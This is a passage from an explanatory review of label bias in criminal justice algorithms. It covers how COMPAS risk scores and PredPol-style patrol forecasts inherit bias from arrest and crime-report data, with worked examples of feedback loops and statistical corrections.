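Zilka and colleagues tested many other settings, varying the share of crimes assigned to people with a record from 30% to 100% and how much past arrests raised a person's chance of being assigned a crime. The size of that second effect can't be estimated from public data. The gap between Black and White people stayed broadly similar. The results for Hispanic people changed a lot with the settings, partly because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for them.

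The tests are less reassuring about the arrest rates themselves. Zilka and colleagues tried multiplying the rates for Black people by two, three and five, and at five the gap on the first score roughly doubled, to 14.2 points. They did not try a smaller racial difference because, they argued, it would not increase the harm. But that test would be needed if the surveys exaggerate the disparity. Their results are good evidence that matching people on arrests can hide a bias, but much weaker evidence of the size of the bias in Harris County.

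### When more information makes a score worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that an extra input can improve a model's predictions of a flawed label while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers often give a model every input they have because they expect useless ones to do no harm, which is reasonable when the label is right.

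Suppose groups A and B live in different neighbourhoods. In each group, 500 people have a 50% chance of offending in any period and 500 have a 10% chance, which keeps the average at 30%. As before, the police catch half of the offenders in A and a quarter of those in B, and they caught the same shares in an earlier period that supplies everyone's past record. One model uses only the past record, and another uses both the past record and the neighbourhood.

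| | Actually re-offend | Score without neighbourhood | Score with neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no past arrest | 27.6% | 10.4% | 13.8% |
| B, no past arrest | 28.9% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| A, past arrest | 43.3% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| B, past arrest | 43.3% | 18.1% | 10.8% |

A clean record is slightly stronger evidence in A than in B that a person won't re-offend, because the police in A catch more offenders. Adding the neighbourhood as an input nevertheless raises the scores of people with clean records in A and lowers the scores of those in B. The mean squared error against re-arrest falls from 0.099 to 0.098, while the error against re-offending rises from 0.243 to 0.245. The change is small, but a developer who can see only the error against re-arrest will keep the input.

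The general proof is short. Let y be the true outcome, v the prediction without the extra input and w the prediction with it. Then:

error of w − error of v = (average of w² − average of v²) + 2 × (average of y × v − average of y × w)

The first bracket cannot be negative, because w averages to v among people who are alike on the other inputs. The second bracket cannot be negative if w is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with y among those people. In that case, adding the input cannot reduce the error on the true outcome, and it will increase the error if it changes the predictions at all.

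For many models, this means a developer should leave out an input that, among otherwise similar people, goes up with re-arrest but down with re-offending. The developer can check the relationship with re-arrest in the files, but establishing the relationship with re-offending requires outside evidence or an assumption about how people behave. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random error, the usual advice to include everything is correct.

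Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Both of their models predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests, and one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really re-offended, so the researchers simulated re-offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted simulated re-offending better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to re-offend than similar people elsewhere, and the model with location did better when they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

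The evidence is firmer in health care, where the researchers had a measure of illness as well as the flawed label. Using a synthetic copy of the patient data from the cost algorithm described earlier, they trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used 128 inputs about current health. The model with fewer inputs found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

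### What the 12–19% gap measures

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, posted in August 2026, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that Black people's COMPAS scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. They got this range from several methods that match or reweight people so that the groups resemble each other on measured characteristics. Elsewhere they describe the same figures as a gap in recidivism rates. They note that another study found a gap of about 11% in pretrial detention, and call the similarity a strong indication that biased arrests drive the COMPAS gap, though "not conclusive proof."

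Their evidence does not support that reading. The appendix gives the outcome as the COMPAS score, so the estimate does not involve re-arrests. The data have 60,789 rows, split equally between scores for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court, and the last is not meant to predict crime. A similar gap in detention adds little support, because detention depends on judges' decisions after an arrest.

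The meaning of "similar" also matters. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables contains no count of past arrests. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so two people with identical answers should get identical scores. Any racial gap among supposedly similar people must therefore come from inputs that the researchers did not fully control for. Past arrests are an obvious candidate, and they could differ because of policing, offending or both. ProPublica's analysis, which also compared scores, did control for the number of past crimes, along with age, sex and later re-arrest, and still reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

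A gap in re-arrest rates would be more relevant, but it could not settle the question alone, because either more offending or a higher chance of arrest can produce it.

The paper argues more broadly that making a tool fairer may reduce its accuracy about crime less than people think, because a tool can become worse at predicting a biased label without becoming worse at predicting crime. This follows from the relation above, but the paper's supporting example is unconvincing. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai forced a model to give both groups similar rates of low-risk predictions, it put about 98% of people in each group into the same category, apparently low risk, according to their table of results. A judge could learn almost nothing from such a model, even though it treats the groups alike.

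### The defence of violent re-arrest

Some defenders of risk scores respond by predicting violent re-arrest separately, since arrests for violence depend less on where officers choose to look. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) does this with data on 300,000 people who appeared in court soon after an arrest in a large metropolitan area. After release, 11% of Black people and 7% of White people were arrested for a violent crime. The rates for non-violent crime were 32% for Black people and 35% for White people.

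The re-arrest rate for violence is about 57% higher for Black people. If policing alone explained that difference, Black offenders would have to be about 57% more likely to be arrested for a violent offense. Evidence from other places makes this unlikely. Victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the racial make-up of arrests for violence, and in the files from 16 states, police were less likely to arrest Black offenders. Berk and Elzarka also point out that most violence is within racial groups, so wrongly releasing violent Black offenders mainly harms Black victims.

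Violent re-arrest also fits the legal purpose of pretrial detention better. Bao and colleagues cite Supreme Court decisions that allow holding someone before trial for only a few reasons, including to prevent violent crime or flight.

But predicting only violent re-arrest does not remove the problem because, as Bao and colleagues reply, arrest rates for violent crime vary too. Violent re-arrests are also rare, which makes them hard to predict. ProPublica found that COMPAS's predictions of violent recidivism were right only 20% of the time, although some of the people counted as mistakes may have reoffended without being caught. The gap of 4.7 points that Zilka and colleagues found for the violent-arrest score is weaker evidence here, because they matched people on drug and property crimes too.

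Some critics prefer convictions to arrests as a measure of crime. Berk and Elzarka object that about 90% of cases end in a plea bargain, and the plea may have little to do with what the person did. They add that past arrests predict future arrests better than past convictions do. The first objection is a good one, but the second does not show that arrests are better evidence of crime, because two measurements made the same way can easily predict each other.

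### The comparison with judges

The other main defence is that a tool only has to improve on the people who would otherwise decide alone. Berk and Elzarka cite research going back to the 1950s in which even simple formulas predicted outcomes more accurately than experts. They also describe a tool that allowed much lighter supervision for low-risk people on probation, who were disproportionately Black. The standard is fair because judges see the same arrest records, and rejecting a tool doesn't make those records more accurate.

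However, judges and risk tools are usually compared by how well their predictions match re-arrest. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar who once worked as a public defender in New Orleans. Mayson took three past arrests as a bad sign in a White man, but thought that in a Black man they might show little more than that he lived in the city. A judge who reasoned this way might be right about crime and still do worse at predicting arrests. Similarly, the correct prediction of 30% for both invented groups matched re-arrest less well than the tool's predictions of 15% and 7.5%.

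This shows that the comparison can unfairly favour the tool, but it doesn't show that real judges make such adjustments well. Tools also don't always predict re-arrest better than people do. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS was correct in about 65% of cases, roughly the same as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

Better predictions may also not change decisions. According to Zilka and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in incarceration or crime after Virginia's judges adopted a risk tool, and no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed. Nobody knows how closely the judges followed the scores. Bao and colleagues describe studies in which judges seemed more likely to depart from a tool's recommendation for Black defendants than for White ones, though the effect on who goes to jail is unclear.

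### Use and law

Courts and parole boards across the United States use these scores mainly for bail and parole and sometimes for sentencing, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's 2026 paper. When Bao and colleagues reviewed practice in 2021, most places left the final decision to the judge, but Kentucky released some low-risk defendants automatically. "High risk" could mean a predicted chance of re-arrest anywhere from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. The Public Safety Assessment's guidelines advised against using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest score.

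In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limitations. In employment, housing and lending, a neutral-looking rule that harms one group disproportionately can be illegal if there is no good business reason for it, but this doctrine does not cover every kind of decision. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai propose that a company selling a tool with a proven discriminatory effect should have to show that the tool's outcome variable is adequate, which for COMPAS would mean defending the use of re-arrest.

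Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts.

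## Patrol predictions that shape their own arrest data

Police departments also use software predictions to choose where to send patrols. These predictions can change the data the software later learns from, because drug possession and some other crimes enter the records mainly where officers patrol. A risk score for an individual can also affect later data, since a detained defendant has little chance to re-offend, but it rarely determines where police look for crime.

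Much of the argument about these systems turns on whether they learn from crimes that officers discovered or from crimes that residents reported.

### Drug records in Oakland

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, published an algorithm adapted from models of earthquakes. It divides a city into small squares and makes a daily forecast for each one:

predicted crime rate = usual rate in the square + a boost from each recent crime there

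The boosts fade with time, as aftershocks do. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of past crimes and no information about individuals.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. For outside evidence, they combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

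Lum and Isaac then counted how often the algorithm would have flagged each square in 2011. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance already in the records, so this result involves no feedback.

To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime in every square the algorithm flagged, and they added these extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would be in the flagged squares. The simulation shows that such a feedback loop is possible, but it can't show how strong a real one would be because the 20% increase was assumed.

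Critics objected that the drug-use estimates are based on where people live, and people do not always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's (HRDAG) *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that roughly 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. A 200-fold difference in drug use between neighbourhoods is therefore hard to believe, though there could still be a much smaller one.

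### Two districts with equal crime

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, coloured by which of two districts it happened in. Each morning an officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other district that day go unrecorded, so they add no balls.

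Suppose the East and West districts have exactly the same amount of crime, but the files start with six records from East and four from West. To keep the arithmetic short, the officer finds one crime every day. One possible week begins like this:

| Day | Chance of patrolling East | Officer goes to | Records afterwards (East, West) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | East | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 64% | East | 8, 4 |
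| 3 | 67% | West | 8, 5 |
| 4 | 62% | East | 9, 5 |
| 5 | 64% | East | 10, 5 |

The files now show twice as much crime in East as in West only because the officer spent four of the five days in East.

Over many days, East's share of patrols settles, but not necessarily at the correct 50%. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records. With six and four starting records, the average final share is 60%, and the chance that it falls within five percentage points of 50% is only about one in five. With 600 and 400, the share would almost certainly stay close to 60%. So when crime is equal, the bias in a long record tends to persist rather than grow, and further patrols don't correct it.

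When crime is unequal, the model runs away. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in East and an 11% chance in West. Then:

chance that the next new record is from West = (West's share × 11) / (West's share × 11 + East's share × 10)

If the records start out even, this chance is 52.4%, which is also West's correct share of patrols. But once West has 52.4% of the records, the chance rises to 54.8%, and when West has 90%, it is 90.8%. The chance is always higher than West's current share of the records, so that share keeps climbing towards 100%.

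This result describes what happens after unlimited time. If each district starts with 100 records and we ignore chance, West gets 60% of the patrols only after it has about 8,650 records, and 90% only after it has more than three trillion. West's share grows faster if the difference in crime between the districts is bigger. It also grows faster if old records are discarded, as PredPol's algorithm does, because each new record then has more weight.

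Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures from Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, gradually removing old records. In the two districts with the most past records, estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

### Discounting crimes found on frequent patrols

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw away some discoveries. If the system had a 60% chance of sending the officer to East, it discards 60% of the crimes found there. Here is the effect over 100 patrols, if the split stays at 60 to 40 and every patrol again finds one crime:

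| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Share of those crimes kept | 40% | 60% |
| Records added | 24 | 24 |

With the correction, equal crime in East and West adds equal numbers of records. East starts with six records and West with four, and the totals become 30 and 28, so East's share falls from 60% to 52%. Without the correction, the totals would be 66 and 44, and East's share would still be 60%. If West had 10% more crime than East, it would gain 10% more records.

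A developer can apply this filter to the data without changing the prediction software. When Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol's algorithm 300 times, its forecasts varied widely from run to run. With the filter, the forecasts stayed near the correct split but were still noisy.

The correction assumes that patrols in both districts find crime at the true rate. If officers catch half of the offences in front of them in East and a quarter in West, the 24 records in each column become 12 and 6, and East again appears to have twice as much crime. The correction removes the effect of how often police visit, but not any difference in what they notice or choose to record. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail if this assumption is wrong.

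Berk (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* that people often blame algorithms for errors that come from the data. This argument is fair for a risk score trained on old arrests but less convincing for patrol software, because the software's earlier forecasts helped determine which crimes are in its current data.

### Crimes that victims report

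Companies replied that these studies used the wrong data. PredPol said that it used neither arrests nor drug offences, though a profile by Upturn, a research and advocacy group, lists drug crime among the offences PredPol tried to predict. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said its crime data came from victims' reports. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018) adds that Oakland did not use PredPol.

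Reports from victims weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for a mixture of discovered and reported incidents. If the two count equally and residents' reports reflect crime perfectly, West's share of patrols in the 10% and 11% example settles at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%, instead of climbing to 100%. For the two Oakland districts, the formula gives the busier one about 60% instead of 57%.

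Patrols may also prevent crime, which none of these models accounts for. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two randomised trials. In Shreveport, Louisiana, researchers found no statistical evidence that prediction-led policing reduced crime. In Pittsburgh, however, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, which would add very little to a model's training data. If patrols prevent crimes that victims would have reported, the feedback loop could even reverse, with fewer records from the places police visit most. A low count could then be the result of frequent patrols or of a low underlying risk of crime.

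The more serious problem with victims' reports is that reporting varies from place to place. Akpinar and colleagues used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Across 19 districts, the share of victims who reported ranged from 13% to 33%. Two of the districts show what this does to the records:

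| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per 1,000 residents in half a year | 180 | 130 |
| Share who reported the crime | 13% | 28% |
| Reports per 1,000 residents | 23 | 36 |

Usaquén has more victims per resident, but Kennedy produces over 50% more reports per resident.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime with these rates and trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes alone. Each day the model picked as hot spots the 50 cells, each one square kilometre, with the highest predicted crime. Usaquén got 20% of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy got 126%. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, had similar errors.

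Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number. But the adjusted hot spots were often in the wrong cells, because a single rate for a whole district can't show which streets had the unreported crimes. The simulation has no feedback, since patrols affect neither crime nor reporting. It shows that a system can misdirect police from the first day even if it uses no arrest data.

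The error may not go in the same direction in the United States as in Bogotá. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. If that pattern held across neighbourhoods, victims' reports would exaggerate violence in Black areas relative to White ones.

### What happened in Los Angeles

The best field experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013 (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*). Officers received a daily map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a police analyst drew it on the others, and the officers did not know which had drawn it. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

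The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division hardly changed. Inside the boxes, though, arrests were much higher on the algorithm's days:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm's map |
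|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's better forecasts, since its boxes also contained more reported crime. The last two columns support this explanation, because arrests per crime did not rise significantly anywhere and fell in Foothill.

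The finding about race is uncertain because there were so few arrests. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +17 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with either no difference or quite a large one.

The experiment compared the algorithm with analysts, so it doesn't show how either differs from ordinary patrol. Brantingham and colleagues also say that they cannot tell whether the arrests were already biased. The design could not reveal a feedback loop either, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same neighbourhoods, so crimes recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps for both. The published version discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol. That is a good reason to want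 a replication, though the random assignment and published counts let readers check much of the analysis.

### Predictions in everyday use

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation published with Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American police agencies. The software predicted more crime in poorer neighbourhoods and in those with fewer White residents. This shows that the forecasts were unequal, but the reporters would have needed true crime rates for each neighbourhood to show that the forecasts were wrong.

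The reporters also looked for an effect on arrests in 11 places that supplied records. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there at the time. The Markup could not tell whether officers had followed the forecasts, because only one agency released enough data to check. If officers mostly ignored them, the forecasts could neither have created a feedback loop nor have prevented much crime.

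The Markup later investigated forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1% matched a reported crime. This counts against the software, but crime in any one small area during one shift is rare, so even a useful forecast would usually be wrong. A fairer test would compare the forecasts' match rate with the rate for randomly chosen areas or areas picked by an analyst.

None of these field studies tracks how a forecast directs a patrol, how the patrol adds a new record, and how that record affects the next forecast. The runaway loop has therefore been shown only in models and simulations, and nobody has measured its size in a working system. The evidence for uneven forecasts and uneven reporting of crime does come from real data.

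### Officers who read the same records

Removing the software would not necessarily remove the loop. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft by González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of crime reports from each of two fictitious neighbourhoods, could also see what share of crimes residents reported, and then guessed which neighbourhood had more crime. A neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate, for example, has 160 crimes, fewer than the 200 in one with 100 reports and a 50% rate.

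The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when it did not. In one version, choosing an area raised its reporting rate in the next round, and one area began with an advantage. In that version, 37% of the captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overestimating crime in the area with the advantage.

An algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not improve the captains' guesses on average. Captains who already adjusted for those rates followed its advice, while those who most needed the correction overruled it. Real patrol decisions involve far more than two numbers, but this is direct evidence that a correct forecast may not be enough to stop the feedback loop between patrols and arrest data.

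Newer simulations still leave out important parts of the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses data from Baltimore, treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. It also applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and ignores any effect of patrols on crime. According to the paper, the direction of the bias could reverse over longer runs.

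Campaigners want governments to act without waiting for better estimates. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that Amnesty International considers such systems discriminatory. The European Union already bans some predictions about individuals, but not forecasts about places. In Britain, where police use both kinds, Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for binding rules on what data police can use, independent testing before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards. Testers who check forecasts only against later police records could miss the feedback loop, because those records partly reflect where the forecasts sent the police.

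## Correcting a flawed label or narrowing the claim

A team that knows its label does not accurately measure the intended construct can correct the label, replace it, or keep it and narrow the claim. Each option requires different evidence and can fail in a different way.

| Choice | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the label | The arrest probability in each group | A wrong probability gives a wrong correction |
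| Combine several proxies | Measures of re-offending whose errors are unrelated | The proxies share an error |
| Report a range of results | Defensible limits on the error | The range is too wide to settle anything |
| Predict something else | Records of the new outcome | The new records have distortions of their own |
| Claim only to predict re-arrest | No new data | The decision depends on crime, not arrest |

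### Dividing by the arrest probability

If police make no wrongful arrests, dividing each hypothetical group's re-arrest rate by its arrest probability recovers the true re-offence rate of 30% in both (15% / 0.50 and 7.5% / 0.25). But if researchers wrongly estimate group A's arrest probability at 40%, its re-offence rate comes out at 15% / 0.40 = 37.5%, and A again looks more dangerous than B. The same ten-point mistake in group B, 15% instead of 25%, would give 7.5% / 0.15 = 50%, because an error of a given size distorts the result more when the arrest probability is lower.

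Dividing corrects a group's rate but doesn't show which people re-offended. To train a model on individual records, a developer can change the loss function so that each re-arrest also stands for the re-offenders the police missed. In group A, each re-arrest counts as two re-offenders and subtracts one person from the total who weren't re-arrested. The 150 re-arrests become 300 re-offenders, and the 850 people not re-arrested become 700. In group B, each re-arrest counts as four re-offenders and subtracts three people, which again gives 300 and 700. A model trained with this loss function learns the right average for each group, provided that every re-offender within a group has the same chance of arrest.

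Adjusting scores without knowing the arrest probability can make them worse. Suppose people in Memphis and Nashville re-offend equally often, but Memphis police make fewer arrests. A tool trained on both cities will predict too many re-arrests in Memphis. If a developer lowers the Memphis scores to match the arrest records, they will become less accurate as predictions of re-offending. Fogliato and colleagues point out this danger in their study of violent arrests.

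### Where the probabilities could come from

Police incident files alone are not enough to estimate arrest probabilities, because they contain only the crimes that police know about. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records in Presence of Unreported Crimes*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) add data from the national survey of victims. They first use 11,145 incidents from the survey to estimate the probability that police hear about a violent crime, given details such as the injury, the weapon and whether the victim knew the offender. They then weight each of about 3.3 million incidents in police files from 16 states by 1 divided by that probability.

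Suppose the police record 60 robberies of a kind that victims report 60% of the time, and 40 of a kind that victims report 20% of the time. Dividing each count by its reporting rate gives 60/0.6 = 100 robberies of the first kind and 40/0.2 = 200 of the second. If the police make 30 arrests, the arrest rate is 30% for recorded robberies but 10% for all 300. Applying one national reporting rate to every incident would be cruder, because the victim survey and the police files contain different mixtures of crime. For example, victims knew the offender in about 60% of the aggravated assaults in the survey and 85% of those in the police files.

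| Offence | Arrests per 100 known crimes, Black offenders | Arrests per 100 known crimes, White offenders | Arrests per 100 estimated crimes, Black offenders | Arrests per 100 estimated crimes, White offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offences | 22 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Robbery | 17 | 33 | 9 | 17 |
| Aggravated assault | 40 | 56 | 25 | 34 |
| Simple assault | 38 | 50 | 18 | 22 |
| All four | 37 | 49 | 17 | 21 |

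The reweighted rates are less than half the originals overall, and the racial gap shrinks from 12 points to 4. The new rates are also imprecise, with standard errors of 5 and 7 points for the overall rates and about 20 points for sex offences, which makes that row almost useless. If the true rate for White offenders were 14% instead of 21%, a re-offence rate calculated by dividing by it would rise by half.

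After Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the details of each crime, White offenders had 23% higher odds of arrest than Black offenders for robbery and about the same odds for the other offences. Among assaults, though, White offenders' odds were much higher when the victim was Black and about equal when the victim was White. Because the racial gap depends on the offence and the victim, a developer shouldn't rely on one correction factor for each race.

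The method assumes that police record every crime they hear about, so the true arrest rates are probably lower still. It also assumes that the details found in both sources fully explain which crimes victims report, although the survey contains little information about location.

Dividing a risk score's predicted probability of re-arrest by the arrest rate doesn't give the probability of re-offence, because the arrest rate is per crime and the re-arrest label is per person. Someone who commits five crimes, each with an independent 20% chance of arrest, has a 67% chance of being arrested at least once. Dividing that 67% by 0.20 would give a re-offence probability of more than 300%.

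Victim surveys cannot measure drug possession, and they contain little about an offender's history. Zilka and colleagues could use a self-report survey to estimate how many people with an arrest record had recently used drugs or driven drunk, because the same respondents answered questions about their arrests and these behaviors. For other crimes, they had to assume that re-arrest approximates re-offending, which is the assumption a correction is supposed to remove.

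*Requirement 1*, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, sets two conditions for a valid risk assessment tool. The tool's developers need a second source of information for reweighting the data and a way to tell whether the reweighting worked. The coalition knew of no tool built this way. The second condition is harder to meet, since a direct test would require knowing who really re-offended.

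### Outcomes that nobody can see

Even a perfect arrest probability would leave other faults in the data. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish five problems that can affect labels when the labels follow from earlier decisions. In bail cases they would look like this:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police do not arrest everyone who re-offends |
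| Intervention effects | Supervision changes whether a person re-offends |
| Selective labels | Nobody can see what a detained person would have done if released |
| Selection bias | Judges release some kinds of people more often than others |
| Confounding | A judge noticed something that affects re-offending but is missing from the files |

Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants, 600 with no criminal record and 400 with a long one. If the judge released them all, 20% of the first group and 50% of the second would re-offend, a total of 320 people, or 32%. The judge releases 500 of the first group and 100 of the second. Police catch half of all re-offenders, so the files show 50 re-arrests in the first group and 25 in the second, or 12.5% of those released. Dividing by 0.50 to account for the re-offenders police miss gives 25%, which is correct for the people the judge released but lower than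 the 32% for all defendants.

Weighting can repair this. Each released person without a record stands for 600/500 = 1.2 defendants, and each one with a long record stands for 400/100 = 4:

(50 × 1.2 + 25 × 4) / 1,000 = 16%

16% / 0.50 = 32%

The repair works only if the judge chose more or less at random among people with long records. If the judge picked the 100 who seemed safest, and only 20 of them re-offend, the same calculation gives 20%. The true figure is still 32%, and no one could detect the mistake from the files.

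Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, combine this weighting with the changed loss function. Their model lets the label's false-positive and false-negative rates depend on the decision. In data from the health-cost algorithm, they found that the cost label marked 37% of patients without high need as high-need if they were outside the extra-care programme, and 64% if they were in it. Closer medical attention in the programme probably raised costs. Parole could affect arrests similarly, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that release conditions influence re-arrest more directly than they influence re-offending.

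When nobody knows the error rates, Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from "anchors", cases in which someone can defend a value for the true risk. Two anchors are enough to find both rates. For example, suppose that 2% of people with no chance of re-offending have a re-arrest, and that a good survey puts the overall re-offence rate at 30%. If 16.4% of everyone has a re-arrest, then:

0.164 = 0.30 × arrest probability + 0.70 × 0.02

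The arrest probability is therefore 50%.

Another possible anchor is the assumption that the person with the highest predicted risk is certain to re-offend. Suppose that person's true risk is only 80%. With a 50% arrest probability, the risk of re-arrest is 40%, and a researcher who relies on the anchor will mistake 40% for the arrest probability. This kind of error could produce the wrong figure of 37.5% for group A. The researchers also tested this anchor on health data from Oregon, where the highest risks were about 81% and 85%, and it produced badly biased estimates.

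In simulations where the true outcomes were known, the full method was 73% to 75% accurate when the researchers gave it the correct error rates, and 65% to 69% accurate when it had to estimate them. A model trained on the true outcomes was about 77% accurate. In one setting, where false positives and false negatives were equally common, a model that ignored the label errors was 75% accurate, better than the method with estimated error rates, so a poorly estimated correction can be worse than none. The researchers inserted the label errors themselves, so the method's performance on real arrest data is unknown.

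### Combining several proxies

A second measure of re-offending can help to reveal how much the first one misses. Suppose a confidential survey of group A gets 180 of the 300 re-offenders to admit a new crime, and 90 of them are among the 150 with a re-arrest. Half of those who admitted a crime have a re-arrest, so if arrest and admission are unrelated among re-offenders, the police caught half of all re-offenders:

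150 × 180 / 90 = 300

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. It undercounts if being in one source makes a person more likely to be in the other. If 80% of the arrested re-offenders admit a crime but only 40% of the others do, 180 people still admit one in the survey, but 120 of them have a re-arrest. The estimate falls to 150 × 180 / 120 = 225. Reconvictions would not work as the second source, because all 120 people with a reconviction in group A also have a re-arrest. The formula would then give 150, which would mean that the police had arrested every re-offender.

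Latent class analysis, a statistical method from the social sciences, extends the idea to three or more proxies and can also estimate false positives. According to *Ground(less) Truth*, its central assumption is that the proxies' errors are independent once the true outcome is fixed. The paper also describes a method by De-Arteaga and colleagues that replaces the recorded outcome with the experts' decision when experts consistently agree. This could correct some labels, but like any agreement check, it would preserve a mistake that all the experts share.

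A simpler check is to train a model on one proxy and test it on several others. A score that predicts re-arrest but not self-reported crime has an obvious problem. Reconviction and return to prison are much easier tests to pass, because both usually depend on an arrest.

### Ranges when the error is unknown

If a team can't defend a single error rate, it can state a plausible range and report all the results consistent with it. Suppose 15% of group A and 7.5% of group B are re-arrested, and a re-offender's chance of arrest is between 40% and 60% in A and between 20% and 30% in B. The re-offence rate is then between 25% and 37.5% in both groups. These results don't show that A is riskier, even though its re-arrest rate is twice as high.

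The same approach works for a tool's error rates. Using the COMPAS data, Fogliato and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest error rates that were possible for a given number of hidden re-offenders, meaning people who re-offended but were not re-arrested. Suppose a tool flags 300 of group A's 1,000 people, including 100 of the 150 who were re-arrested, and that another 150 people re-offended without being re-arrested. The tool's error rates then depend on how many of those hidden re-offenders it flagged.

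| Measure | Tested on re-arrest | Tool flagged all the hidden re-offenders | Tool flagged two-thirds of them | Tool flagged none of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offenders whom the tool flagged | 24% | 7% | 14% | 29% |
| Re-offenders whom the tool missed | 33% | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| Flagged people who re-offended | 33% | 83% | 67% | 33% |

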